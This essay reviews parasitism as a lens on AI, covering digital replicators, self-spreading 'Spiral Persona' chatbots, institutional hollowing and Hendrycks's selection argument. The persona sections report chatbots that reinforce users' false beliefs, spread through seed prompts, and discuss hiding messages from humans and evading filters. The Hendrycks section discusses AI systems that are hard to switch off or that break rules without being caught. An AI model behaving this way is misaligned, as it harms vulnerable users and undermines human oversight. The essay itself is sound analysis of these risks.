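The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that AI systems will develop selfish drives while people control their reproduction. He does worry about AI that replicates in the wild, but finds some reassurance in biology. Boudry (2026) writes in *What Does AI Want?* that parasites "almost never kill off their host populations" and that viruses often become less lethal.

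The formula for R0 shows why a parasite may die out before it kills all its hosts. As hosts die, S falls. A parasite with an initial R0 of 5 can't persist once fewer than a fifth of the original hosts remain available, because each infection then causes fewer than one new infection on average. Once the parasite is gone, the surviving hosts can recover, unless so few are left that chance events wipe them out.

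*Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (2024) describes several ways this protection fails. A second species may tolerate the parasite and keep infecting the vulnerable one until none are left. The parasite may survive outside any host, such as in water. Or transmission may not depend on how crowded the hosts are, as with sexually transmitted infections, since animals look for mates even when mates are scarce.

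Tasmanian devils suffer from a contagious cancer that spreads when they bite one another, often during mating. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006) warned that such a disease could in theory eliminate its only host, but reported no known case in which a parasite confined to one species had driven that species extinct. Boudry's remark is therefore well founded for parasites with a single host.

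The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of many amphibian species and spreads through water. Tadpoles can carry it while adults die, and tolerant species can pass it to vulnerable ones. *Bioclimatic and anthropogenic variables shape the occurrence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* cites research linking the fungus to declines in more than 500 species and the presumed extinction of 90, as well as work disputing those numbers. Whole amphibian communities have collapsed in Panama, Costa Rica, Peru and eastern Australia.

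Evidence for individual species can be weak. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (Heard, Smith and Ripp, 2011) reviewed the species listed as threatened by the disease. Researchers had confirmed that the fungus made the animals ill in only 14% of them. Some of the rest may have been dying from other causes, or nobody may have looked in time. Even if the true number of extinctions is well below 90, the fungus is a serious exception to Boudry's rule.

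The evidence supports his second point about as well as his first. Myxoma virus did become less lethal, but its lethality levelled off while it was still killing most infected rabbits, and the rabbits' resistance then probably pushed virulence up again. Hosts may also survive because they change. In a model in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* (2026), extinction was generally less likely when hosts could adapt, and least likely when they could recover with immunity. It was more likely when the disease could return from a reservoir.

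Whether this reassurance applies to AI depends on what the AI lives on. A program that copies itself from computer to computer has computers as its hosts, so if it harms people, a fall in the number of people does not slow its spread. Similarly, the fungus keeps spreading among tolerant frogs after a vulnerable species has gone. The survival of a host population is also a very low standard of safety, since rabbits survived as a species through an epidemic that killed nearly every rabbit it infected.

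### Parasites among digital replicators

Parasites can also appear in software without anyone designing them. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) uses a simulated world called Stringmol, in which short programs copy other programs that attach to them. The researchers filled part of a grid with copies of a hand-written replicator of 65 instructions and let small copying errors accumulate.

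Parasites arose almost immediately. They were shorter programs that could not copy anything themselves but could attach to a replicator and get it to copy them. Replicators copied them faster because they were short. They did harm by taking up copying time. In earlier versions of the experiment, where any program could meet any other, such parasites soon drove everything extinct. On the grid, programs could meet only their neighbours, so some replicators could escape, but 12 of the 20 runs still ended in extinction before two million steps.

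In the surviving runs, replicators evolved defences. In one run, they first evolved an otherwise useless step that slowed all copying, which reduced the parasites' speed advantage. Later they checked each partner and copied it only if it contained a certain instruction. New parasites soon appeared that passed the check, and the replicators added further checks. At one point only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. With so few parasites left, the defences took time but brought little benefit, so simpler replicators spread and parasites came back.

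New parasites kept arising from damaged replicators, while old parasite lineages contributed little, so removing every parasite would have helped only temporarily. These strings are far simpler than any AI system, and copying is the only activity in their world. But the experiment does show that Boudry's rule does not hold for all replicating systems, since parasites can destroy a small, closed population of hosts that has no refuge.

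### Chatbot personas that users help to spread

A chatbot can play many characters, or personas, depending on what the user writes and how the company trained it. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes personas that encouraged their users to create more such personas. She looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mainly on Reddit. She calls them Spiral Personas because they write constantly about spirals, recursion and their own awakening.

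She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, nearly always among users of ChatGPT 4o. In a typical case, the user announces that their AI has "awakened", gives it a name and begins posting on its behalf. Within a month or two, the AI is writing most of the posts, and the pair start a project together.

Two kinds of project make the comparison with a parasite more than a figure of speech. The first is what users call seeds, short prompts that bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. The second is what users call spores, files that describe a particular persona so that the user can restore it later or move it to another company's model. Many pairs also write long manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting them into future models' training data.

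Lopez considers most of these relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforce users' false beliefs. She doesn't assume that the personas intend harm, since a parasite such as a tapeworm can do harm without intending to. Some cases seemed harmless to her, and the outcomes she reports range from preventing a suicide to causing one. Most cases didn't involve psychosis. The users most often affected seemed to be people who took psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness or a brain injury, or were drawn to mysticism.

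Her method suits a first description of something new, but claims about which users are at risk require knowing how common the personas are and whether the chatbot caused the false beliefs. Her method can't show how common the personas are, because people who talk to one privately leave no posts to find. It also can't show that the chatbot caused the beliefs, because she had no comparison group and people already inclined to mysticism may seek out such conversations.

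### The text as the parasite

Lopez treats the persona as the active party and the language model as the material it lives in. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) argues instead that the parasite is the pattern of text that can pass between people and models, as a virus passes between cells. He considers the persona only a symptom, because he thinks that the persona, like a user who posts seeds, isn't what multiplies.

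A persona may therefore be kind and sincere while the text behind it spreads because it takes over people's time. Selection could also favour texts that produce distressed personas, if users respond to the distress by spreading the text. Douglas concludes that people should judge the pattern by its effects, however pleasant the persona. His view fits seeds well, because users copy a short text and each chatbot makes its own character from it. It fits spores less well, because they are meant to preserve one character.

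He then applies the theory of virulence to four routes by which a pattern might spread.

| Route | Biological counterpart | Harm to users that selection could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | Close contact between hosts | Low |
| Posts that the user writes for other people | An insect that carries the parasite | Higher, if the user can still post |
| Text that ends up in training data | Spores in soil or water | Highest |
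| Messages between AI systems | Contact between hosts of another species | No limit, since users play no part |

The first row needs a correction. A persona that stays with one user and never reaches another has an R0 of zero, however long the relationship lasts. It survives because the user carries it from one conversation or model to the next, which resembles transmission from parent to offspring more than transmission by contact between hosts. This correction strengthens Douglas's argument, because biologists' best evidence that parasites become milder comes from parasites passed from parent to offspring.

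The second and third rows have weaker support. The claim about insects doesn't hold in general. The claim about spores holds under some conditions, but in viruses, Douglas's own comparison, the data tend to point the other way. The reason may not apply to text, though. A virus that builds a tougher shell may have fewer resources left for multiplying, but a manifesto can sit on a server for ten years without losing anything.

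The last row resembles the myxoma case. A parasite that lives mainly in one host can do enormous damage in another, and Douglas notes that many of the worst human epidemics came from animals. He regards this as an intuition and is unsure whether patterns passed between AI systems would become harmful to people.

### Four predictions and a date

The first of Douglas's four predictions from the comparison is that the patterns will split into distinct strains within about a year. Some strains would keep up long private relationships, others would spread fast in public, and they would attract different kinds of user. He named late 2026 as the time to check. Personas that still looked much alike then would be evidence against strong selection, and single personas that used several routes at once would count against the whole approach.

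Second, he expects the patterns to keep the features that help them spread, such as a wish for continuity, advocacy for AI rights and sharing seeds. He expects spirals and alchemical symbols to drift or disappear, because other decoration would work just as well. He admits that ideas don't always change this way. Christianity has kept some of its imagery for thousands of years.

The third prediction is that, if companies train their models against these personas, subtler versions will appear within months. It would be hard to tell whether selection or planning produced them, because people who want to keep their companions will look for ways around a filter, and Lopez had already found personas discussing how to hide their messages from humans. Douglas suggests checking whether new evasions look like the result of careful reasoning or trial and error.

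The fourth is that there will be many very mild cases of harm and some severe ones that keep occurring, with few in between. He is least sure of this one. It would be hard to test because severe cases reach the news and mild ones mostly go unseen, so a count based on public reports could show almost any pattern.

Lopez's account describes the situation in 2025, before Douglas wrote, so it can serve as a baseline for the first prediction but not as a test of it. To test the prediction fairly, researchers would need to repeat her search in late 2026 with the same search terms on the same sites, then sort the posts by route, style and type of user without knowing the date of each post. Neither essay contains such a comparison.

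The patterns may not spread from user to user at all. Lopez believes that ChatGPT 4o was almost the only model to produce these personas without a seed, and she links their sudden rise to a change OpenAI made to it in late March. This suggests that many users got the personas directly from the same model rather than from each other. If each seed led to less than one new persona on average, the seeds would die out once OpenAI changed or withdrew the model, and selection would have little to act on. Douglas allows for both routes, since he compares the patterns to prions, misfolded proteins that can arise on their own and then convert others. To find out which route matters more, someone would have to trace where new users got their prompts.

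A comment under Douglas's essay offers an explanation that doesn't involve a parasite. Vaguely spiritual writing is common in training data and holds some people's attention strongly, so a chatbot trained to please or engage users may produce it even if nobody is spreading it. This would explain why most cases involved one version of one product. It doesn't explain why seeds work on other models, though a model that follows instructions will play many characters on request.

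Douglas lists several ways the comparison could fail. Texts can mix freely, so a strain may not stay distinct long enough to adapt. Language models can reason, and a pattern that includes the advice to try different approaches could improve faster than a parasite that evolves blindly. Companies replace their models every few months, whereas parasites have had long periods to adapt to their hosts. People control the training, products and websites, so they can change the environment in which any selection takes place.

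He expects that patterns competing for the same user will become more harmful. *The most virulent parasite determines virulence in coinfection* (Rafaluk, Pike and colleagues, 2026) compared single and double infections in 68 animal datasets. On average, two parasites together did about as much harm as the worse one did alone. The study measured harm to individual animals over a short time, so it doesn't rule out that competition makes parasites evolve greater virulence. It does suggest that a user with two such personas isn't necessarily twice as badly off.

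The other is detection. Lopez noticed that moderators of ordinary discussion groups quickly shut these posts down. A pattern that makes its users behave strangely attracts attention, which may limit its spread well before any user becomes too ill to post. Douglas points out that the attention could also help it spread, because a dramatic breakdown makes people curious. Which effect is larger probably depends on the website.

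He suggests filtering such texts out of training data and changing how chatbots remember users and take on characters. He is less confident in these remedies than in his predictions, and he worries that companies might respond by removing all personality from their models.

### Whether ChatGPT is a parasite

An ordinary chatbot has no seeds or spores, but it might still be a parasite on the person who uses it. Hu-Bolz and Stovold, whose 2025 paper described the loop in which a user relies on a machine and loses practice, used a game between a user, a machine and their environment to try to find out. Each has two possible states: the user knows the task well or doesn't, the machine runs on a strong model or a weak one, and the environment is complex or simple. The user learns by trial and error which kind of prompt brings the greatest reward.

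To detect parasitism, they used a measure called transfer entropy. The transfer entropy from user to machine is:

T = H(next machine state, given its present state) − H(next machine state, given its present state and the user's)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose the machine's present state leaves its next state as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit. The transfer entropy from user to machine is one bit if knowing the user's state removes all of that uncertainty, and zero if it removes none. Swapping user and machine gives the flow from machine to user.

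In one set of 50 simulated runs, the machine depended heavily on the user, but the user learned almost nothing from the machine. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this behaviour parasitic. However, the user learned so little because they had set the machine's influence on the user to nearly zero before the runs began.

The result also doesn't match the loop it is meant to illustrate, because the machine hardly affects the user in the simulation. A dependent user would follow the machine closely, which would make the flow from machine to user large, so the worst case of dependence could look like a balanced partnership by this measure.

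One-way flow needn't be harmful either. A doctor listening to a patient receives far more information than the patient does, and may use it to cure the patient. Transfer entropy measures neither the machine's gain nor the user's loss. If the machine benefits from what it learns and the user is unaffected, the relation is commensalism, like that between an orchid and the tree it grows on.

The follow-up, *Parasitic Masquerade* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2026), deals with the first of these problems. It simulated a society of expert users, casual users, cooperative machines and extractive machines, and measured influence by removing the link between humans and machines, rerunning the model and seeing how much changed. This is a better method because two series can move together merely by responding to the same environment. In the parasitic version, casual users' average knowledge rose from 0.07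 to more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also became less uncertain about their environment than users in the mutualistic version, with an entropy of 3.10 compared with 3.36.

Hu-Bolz and Stovold conclude that parasitism can look like learning, since these users believe what the machines lead them to believe. That could well happen to real people, but the equations don't include it. In the model, a user's beliefs can move only towards the truth or back towards ignorance, so no user can become confident of something false. The users in the parasitic version therefore end up closer to the truth. Hu-Bolz and Stovold also label some machines extractive from the start, and leave open whether such behaviour could emerge by itself.

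Applied to real conversations, transfer entropy could still show whether a chatbot adapts to its user more than the user adapts to it, and whether that changes over a year. Hu-Bolz and Stovold plan user studies to calibrate their model. To find out whether the exchange leaves users worse off, researchers would have to test what people can do without the chatbot, before and after months of use, and compare them with similar people who never used it.

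## Institutions as hosts: how AI can draw on them and weaken them

A person who loses a skill by relying on a chatbot can still ask a colleague for help. If the colleagues have lost it too, the damage extends to the institution they work in. An institution is a lasting arrangement through which people cooperate, such as a court, a university, a newspaper or a market. It is hollowed out when it loses the human skill, participation or authority that made it work but keeps its outward form. A court would be hollow if its judges still signed the sentences but could no longer tell whether a computer's recommendation was wrong.

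Calling an institution a host requires showing that AI gains from it and that the institution loses as a result. It also matters whether the loss harms AI in turn, because without that penalty there is little reason to expect restraint. A parasite that needs living hosts, for example, does worse if it kills them too fast.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment in 2025, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems have also depended on human labour and thought, so they failed if they neglected people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence.

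In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, less money reaches workers, and a strike no longer stops production.

The argument about culture is the closest to biology. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, even harmful ideas have needed people to pass them on, and communities that adopted ruinous ones tended to lose out to others. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat an idea among themselves, the idea can survive whatever happens to the people who believe it.

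Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing Chat adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, so the case shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another but not that it can spread without people.

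### The state, step by step

AI could reduce the tax a government gains from educating its people. Suppose a government spends £10 billion on schools, and the better-educated workers later pay an extra £12 billion in tax, so the schools pay for themselves. If AI takes over half of those people's work and the extra tax falls to £6 billion, the schools cost the government a net £4 billion. It may keep them open because voters want them, but it has lost a financial reason to do so. It also collects more tax from AI companies, which gives it more reason to please them.

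Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

A government can't treat people too badly if it recruits its soldiers and police from among them, because those forces may refuse orders or let the government fall. Automated weapons would not refuse orders over how people are treated, and automated surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grows.

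If AI also drafts and interprets legislation, the rules may become too complicated for people to use without AI's help. Politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. Citizens would still vote, but their votes would have less effect on what the state does. Governments have reasons to take each of these steps, since AI could make administration cheaper and a government that refuses it may fall behind its rivals.

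The argument depends on how much of a government's care for its citizens comes from needing their work. States already spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. The rentier states therefore show only that a government can neglect people it doesn't need. Elections may protect people for a long time if they work well before tax revenue stops coming from wages.

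### How losses spread from one domain to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can run in any direction, so a healthy institution may not rescue a failing one in the way a government can by regulating a market. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public policy and public attitudes to smoking. A company that has replaced its workers with AI can likewise spend some of the savings on lobbying for looser rules.

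Fixing one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, it replaces their lost income. But they then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government also regulates AI-written news and entertainment to protect them, it gains power over what they read about it.

The expectation that AI will soon take over a profession can also damage it. Students may avoid the profession, and employers may stop training beginners. The resulting shortage gives employers a reason to buy AI even if it does the work less well than trained people would have.

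### The critique that gradual scenarios leave out society

If losses can spread between institutions, resistance can too. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. He objects that the feedback in both scenarios only makes matters worse, with people losing influence and doing little about it.

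Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, if the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs that bad management caused, the political effect may be much the same as if AI had caused them.

People also organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in film and television. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between people whose living depends on AI companies and people who have lost work or independence to those companies.

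Early decisions can also have lasting effects. In Britain, an 1846 law settled which railway track width would prevail, and in the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty. Choices about AI may be as hard to undo, and they differ from place to place. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, while China's government controls deployment more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists.

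The critique is right that a forecast needs to include people's reactions. Kulveit and colleagues propose some, such as taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight, but they expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because countries that adopt them would give up wealth and power. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.

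Resistance can also damage the institution it is meant to protect. In a 2026 review for the legal website Jotwell, Paul Horwitz recalls a strike by American typesetters against new technology. The strike didn't keep the technology out, and it helped put four newspapers out of business.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to supply a missing mechanism. In this account, governments keep moving money and staff from long-term planning to the most visible crisis. The analysts who could have challenged an AI system's advice leave, and rebuilding their departments costs more than anyone will pay. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards that let people contest decisions. These figures come from a simulation, so they follow from the equations Sahoo chose and are not evidence about any real government.

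Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring trends such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. If these measures rose steadily whether or not a country had strong unions and strict rules, Jedlička's mechanisms would look weak. If they levelled off or reversed after protests, the gradual scenario would need revision.

### Expertise, decisions and human contact

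The law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI does three kinds of damage to courts, universities and the press, even when people use it as its designers intended.

AI can weaken an institution by eroding its expertise. When one employee takes over from another, the newcomer learns how the work is done and adapts it to new conditions. If software takes over instead, nobody learns the work, and the displaced employee gets out of practice.

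AI also hides how institutions make decisions. A patient whose insurer uses software to reject claims may see a higher bill without learning which rule the software applied or whether that rule was reasonable. Replacing people with AI also removes those who might have objected. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided that a warning of American missiles was false and disobeyed his orders to report it.

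Finally, they argue that AI isolates people. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI-made work that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of those who had received it, 54% saw the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. The survey measured opinions of colleagues, so it doesn't show that organisations worked less well as a result.

AI can weaken courts and tax offices by making decisions that nobody can explain. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax authority that demands $100,000 because its AI system found an unpaid bill. The officials don't know how the system reached the figure, so the taxpayer can't check it for mistakes, and other people can't tell whether the same rule would apply to them.

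University students may hand over to AI the work they would have learned from. AI use can also weaken trust between students and teachers. In a Center for Democracy and Technology survey cited by Hartzog and Silbey, half the students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Newspapers also depend on trust, which they earn by checking facts and publishing corrections. A flood of cheap AI-written articles makes that work harder to recognise and to pay for.

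Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey never settle what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract of his reply, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he writes that they seem to have in mind courts and universities as they ought to be. Many people can't afford a lawyer, and without imperfect advice from AI they would get none. An institution that serves such people badly could improve by using AI, even if AI would make an ideal institution worse.

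Horwitz admires the paper but makes a different objection. He thinks respect for institutional roles was declining before AI. In 2020, for example, reporters at The New York Times protested against the editor of the opinion pages, which are separate from the news pages, and the publisher gave way. Horwitz compares AI to an accelerant on a house already burning. If he is right, removing AI would slow the damage but not stop it.

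Under the argument about expertise, every result is also a loss, because staff lose their skills if the AI is right and have to correct it if it is wrong. Both can happen, but a hospital would still want to know whether its patients did better overall. Hartzog and Silbey add that AI can only look backwards because it learns from existing data. That claim is too strong in mathematics, where a program can check a new proof without comparing it with anything people have written.

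The loss of skill isn't inevitable either. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people learned when AI gave them explanations but left the decision to them. When AI gave recommendations instead, people's decisions improved immediately but they learned less. Hartzog and Silbey themselves describe universities resisting a technology company's terms. When companies selling legal databases offered law schools discounts for training students on their products, some universities built free public databases.

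### When lost skill makes AI hard to give up

Frigerio and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a group of people could lose its skills. Each person does a task either unaided or with AI, and tends to copy whoever does better. The payoffs are:

Unaided: b × s

With AI: a − c × x

Here s is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, b is the value of fully skilled work, and a is the value of AI-assisted work when few people use AI. The share of people who use AI is x. The term c × x is the value AI users lose because their results resemble each other's. Skill rises towards 1 while a person works unaided and falls towards a minimum while they use AI.

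If the minimum is 0, average skill settles at 1 − x. In a simplified version of the model, where everyone has roughly the average skill, AI pays better when:

a − c × x > b × (1 − x)

With b = 1, a = 0.6 and c = 0.25, this is true when x is above about 0.53. Once skills have adjusted, a group where 60% use AI moves towards nearly everyone using it, and a group where 40% use it moves towards nearly everyone working unaided.

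Each person earns 1 if everyone works unaided, but only 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 if everyone uses AI. Yet once everyone uses AI, nobody wants to stop, because a person with no skill left would at first earn nothing without it.

The change is also hard to reverse. Frigerio and colleagues let a few people switch at random and slowly raised the parameter *a*. The group kept working mostly unaided until *a* reached about 0.93, then switched to AI. When the researchers lowered *a* again, the group didn't switch back until *a* had fallen to about 0.33. A tax that only cancelled AI's latest improvement would therefore not bring the old skills back.

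This trap is weaker when people rarely change how they work, because those who work without AI stay highly skilled and have little reason to switch. But the population may then divide into experts and people who depend on AI. More varied AI output can strengthen the trap by removing a disadvantage of using AI.

In the model, using AI always erodes skill, but the experiments with explanations contradict this. Most of the experiments are also too short to show whether lost skills stay lost. AI users rarely lose all their skill, and if the model's minimum skill were 0.5 instead of 0, the trap would exist only for values of a between 0.75 and 1 (ignoring random switching).

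### Stack Overflow and the shared stock of knowledge

In Frigerio and colleagues' model, AI works equally well however unskilled people become. The term "knowledge collapse" describes a further danger, in which people stop adding to the knowledge they share and the stock itself deteriorates. A simple equation shows how slowly this can happen:

dK/dt = n − d × K

If a tenth of the useful answers in a public archive go out of date each year and people add 100 new ones a year, the archive holds steady at 1,000. If people then add only 10 a year, it shrinks towards 100, but it still has about 914 useful answers after one year and about 547 after seven. Anyone who asks a chatbot instead of using the archive saves time today and shrinks the archive by almost nothing, so no individual has much reason to stop.

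Stack Overflow is the best-measured example. It supplied chatbots with training material, and the number of new questions on the site then fell by more than half. Poleg cautions in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that counts of these questions describe one website, not programming as a whole.

For a time, the remaining questions were more valuable in one respect, because more of them were novel. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and a colleague named Li of about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They called a question novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. Around the arrival of ChatGPT, novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month.

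That increase can't have lasted. The two figures imply that people had been asking about 43,000 novel questions a month. By July 2026, they were asking 1,442 questions a month in total, according to PPC Land, so the number of novel ones must have fallen by at least 96%. The early result fits Han and colleagues' finding that the remaining questions became harder, but it isn't evidence that people still bring the site many new problems.

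It is less clear whether the site's loss harms AI. Sharma says AI systems are "thinning the source that created them." However, a programmer who pastes an error message into a chatbot, tries the suggested fix and reports that it failed has written something much like a Stack Overflow post. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to learn from it, but other programmers never see it. The public can therefore lose an archive while the company keeps receiving new problems from its users.

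### Wikipedia, news, open-source software and peer review

Wikipedia's volunteers write text that AI developers use for training and that chatbots look up to answer questions. A reader who gets the answer from a chatbot doesn't see the article, so they can't correct a mistake in it or become an editor. To measure how many readers Wikipedia loses this way, researchers have to separate human visits from automated ones, because a rise in AI companies' visits could hide a fall in human ones. If Wikipedia lost editors, AI answers would get worse only on subjects where the facts change, such as who the mayor of a city is. An existing article on the Battle of Hastings can stay useful for years without an editor.

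News publishers have more to lose, because many earn their revenue from advertising and subscriptions that depend on visits. If a search engine answers a question with a summary of a publisher's article, the reader may not click through to it. A fair test would run the same searches with and without summaries and compare the clicks, since the topics that attract summaries may differ from those that don't. Here AI does need a living host, because old text can't show what a town council decided last night. If the only reporter who attends the council's meetings loses her job, a chatbot will have no report of them to summarise.

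Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and AI models learn from its code. Its maintainers, often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. With AI, a stranger can write a plausible bug report in a minute, but the maintainer may need an hour to check it. Suppose a project receives ten reports a week and half are genuine, so the maintainer spends ten hours to find five bugs. If AI adds 40 reports, four of them genuine, the maintainer needs 50 hours to find nine bugs, and the time per bug rises from 2 hours to 5.6. AI can also help check reports, so the number of reports alone doesn't measure the burden.

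If the maintainer gives up, the old code remains available for training AI. But faults that nobody repairs would affect both the AI systems that run on the software and everyone else who uses it.

In peer review, other experts check research before it is published. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they work independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If all three pass on the verdict of the same AI model, which also has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, they all miss it 20% of the time. Peer review would then be hollowed out, because the journal would still receive three reviews but they would catch fewer flaws. Counting AI-written reviews can show how common the practice is, but only a test with known errors can show whether reviews have become worse. Bad papers would also introduce errors into models trained on them, though probably years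 later.

### Model collapse and synthetic data

If people publish less, developers may train new models on text that older models generated. Doing this repeatedly can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety that affects rare knowledge first.

Suppose one answer in 100 mentions an unusual fault, and a developer trains a model on 100 answers drawn at random. The chance that none of them mentions the fault is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the model never mentions the fault, and neither does any later model that learns only from this one. Common answers are almost certain to appear in the sample. Real training collections are much larger, but a fact that appears in one in a million documents still has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random million.

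Keeping the original human answers prevents this kind of loss, because the fault stays in the collection however much machine-written text the developer adds. Adding new human answers also helps. If ten of every 100 training answers are new and written by people, a fault that has disappeared has about a 10% chance of returning with each new model. Collapse therefore mainly threatens developers who discard human text or can no longer tell it apart from machine-written text.

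An old archive contains nothing about a programming tool that came out last week. Synthetic data, which a computer generates for training, can sometimes fill this gap. A model can write 100 programs for the new tool, run them all and keep the five that work. The useful information comes from the test, so no person has to write anything. The same method works for mathematical proofs. It works less well for a funny story or a fair sentence, because people have to judge the results.

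Science lies in between. Hartzog and Silbey quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects that much of science will require new instruments and experiments, not just more thought about existing data. Instruments can collect new data without people writing it down. AI may therefore always need new information about the world but need less and less of it from people, except when that information is about people.

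### Who pays for the damage

Even if losing an institution would harm AI, developers won't necessarily hold back from weakening it. They share their hosts, so each one bears only part of the damage it does. Suppose six developers all use a public website, and each could help to preserve it by giving up $1 million in revenue. If each sacrifice brings the group $3 million in benefits, shared equally, the developer that makes it recovers only $500,000 of the $1 million it gave up. Each developer therefore does better by leaving the sacrifice to the others, even though all six would be better off if they all made it.

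Unlike parasites, AI developers can sign contracts to pay the institutions they draw on. A newspaper that can keep non-paying companies from using its articles can charge for new reporting, and a developer that needs that reporting has a reason to keep the newspaper in business. Stack Overflow is in a weaker position, because anyone can already reuse its old answers and it has few new ones to sell.

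## Whether selection favours AI that disregards humans

A developer that gives up revenue to keep a shared website running may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. If competition generally works like this, the AI that spreads could be the AI that takes least account of people, even though no developer wants this. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this is likely. His critics reply that people breed AI much as they breed dogs, and can select for docility in both.

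### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. The lancet liver fluke, for example, gets into cattle by making an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow may eat it. Under this definition, a program that replaces a clerk and so ends up in more offices has often behaved selfishly, even if it contains no information about clerks. The definition also covers much of ordinary commerce. Evidence that selection favours AI that is selfish in this sense would therefore not show that it favours AI that is hostile to people.

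The first premise relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three:

- Companies, armies and private users adapt AI to different purposes, so the systems differ.
- Developers reuse code, training data and designs, so new systems resemble old ones even when the developers train them from scratch.
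- Customers choose some systems over others, and rival developers imitate the successful ones.

It helps an AI system spread if people find it useful, even if it only seems useful. Systems that companies can't easily switch off will also tend to last longer.

Competition limits how careful AI developers can be. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI may seldom break the law, but it has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better overall. He thinks competition has already affected how AI is built. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves because these performed better, even though they are much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will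 give up a safety property for performance, but it doesn't show that newer systems have less regard for people, since Deep Blue had none.

### Why the usual routes to altruism may fail

Many animals help each other, so Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms could lead AI to help humans. One mechanism is kinship. Biologists expect a gene for helping relatives to spread when:

r × b > c

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rb > c, where r is how closely the two animals are related, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is what the helper loses. For full siblings r is 0.5, so the benefit has to be more than twice the loss. AI and humans share no ancestry, so r is 0 and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour helping. For two identical copies of an AI system r is 1, so selection would favour helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses.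 Kinship would therefore lead AI systems to favour each other over people.

Another mechanism is reciprocity, in which one individual helps another and expects help in return. Suppose that helping a person costs an AI system 2 units and that the person's return favour is worth 5. Helping pays if the chance of getting the favour exceeds 40%. If the AI becomes so capable that the favour is worth only 1 unit to it, helping never pays. Hendrycks points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. A good reputation among humans would lose its value in the same way. (Some formal models of selection examine how human responses could change this.)

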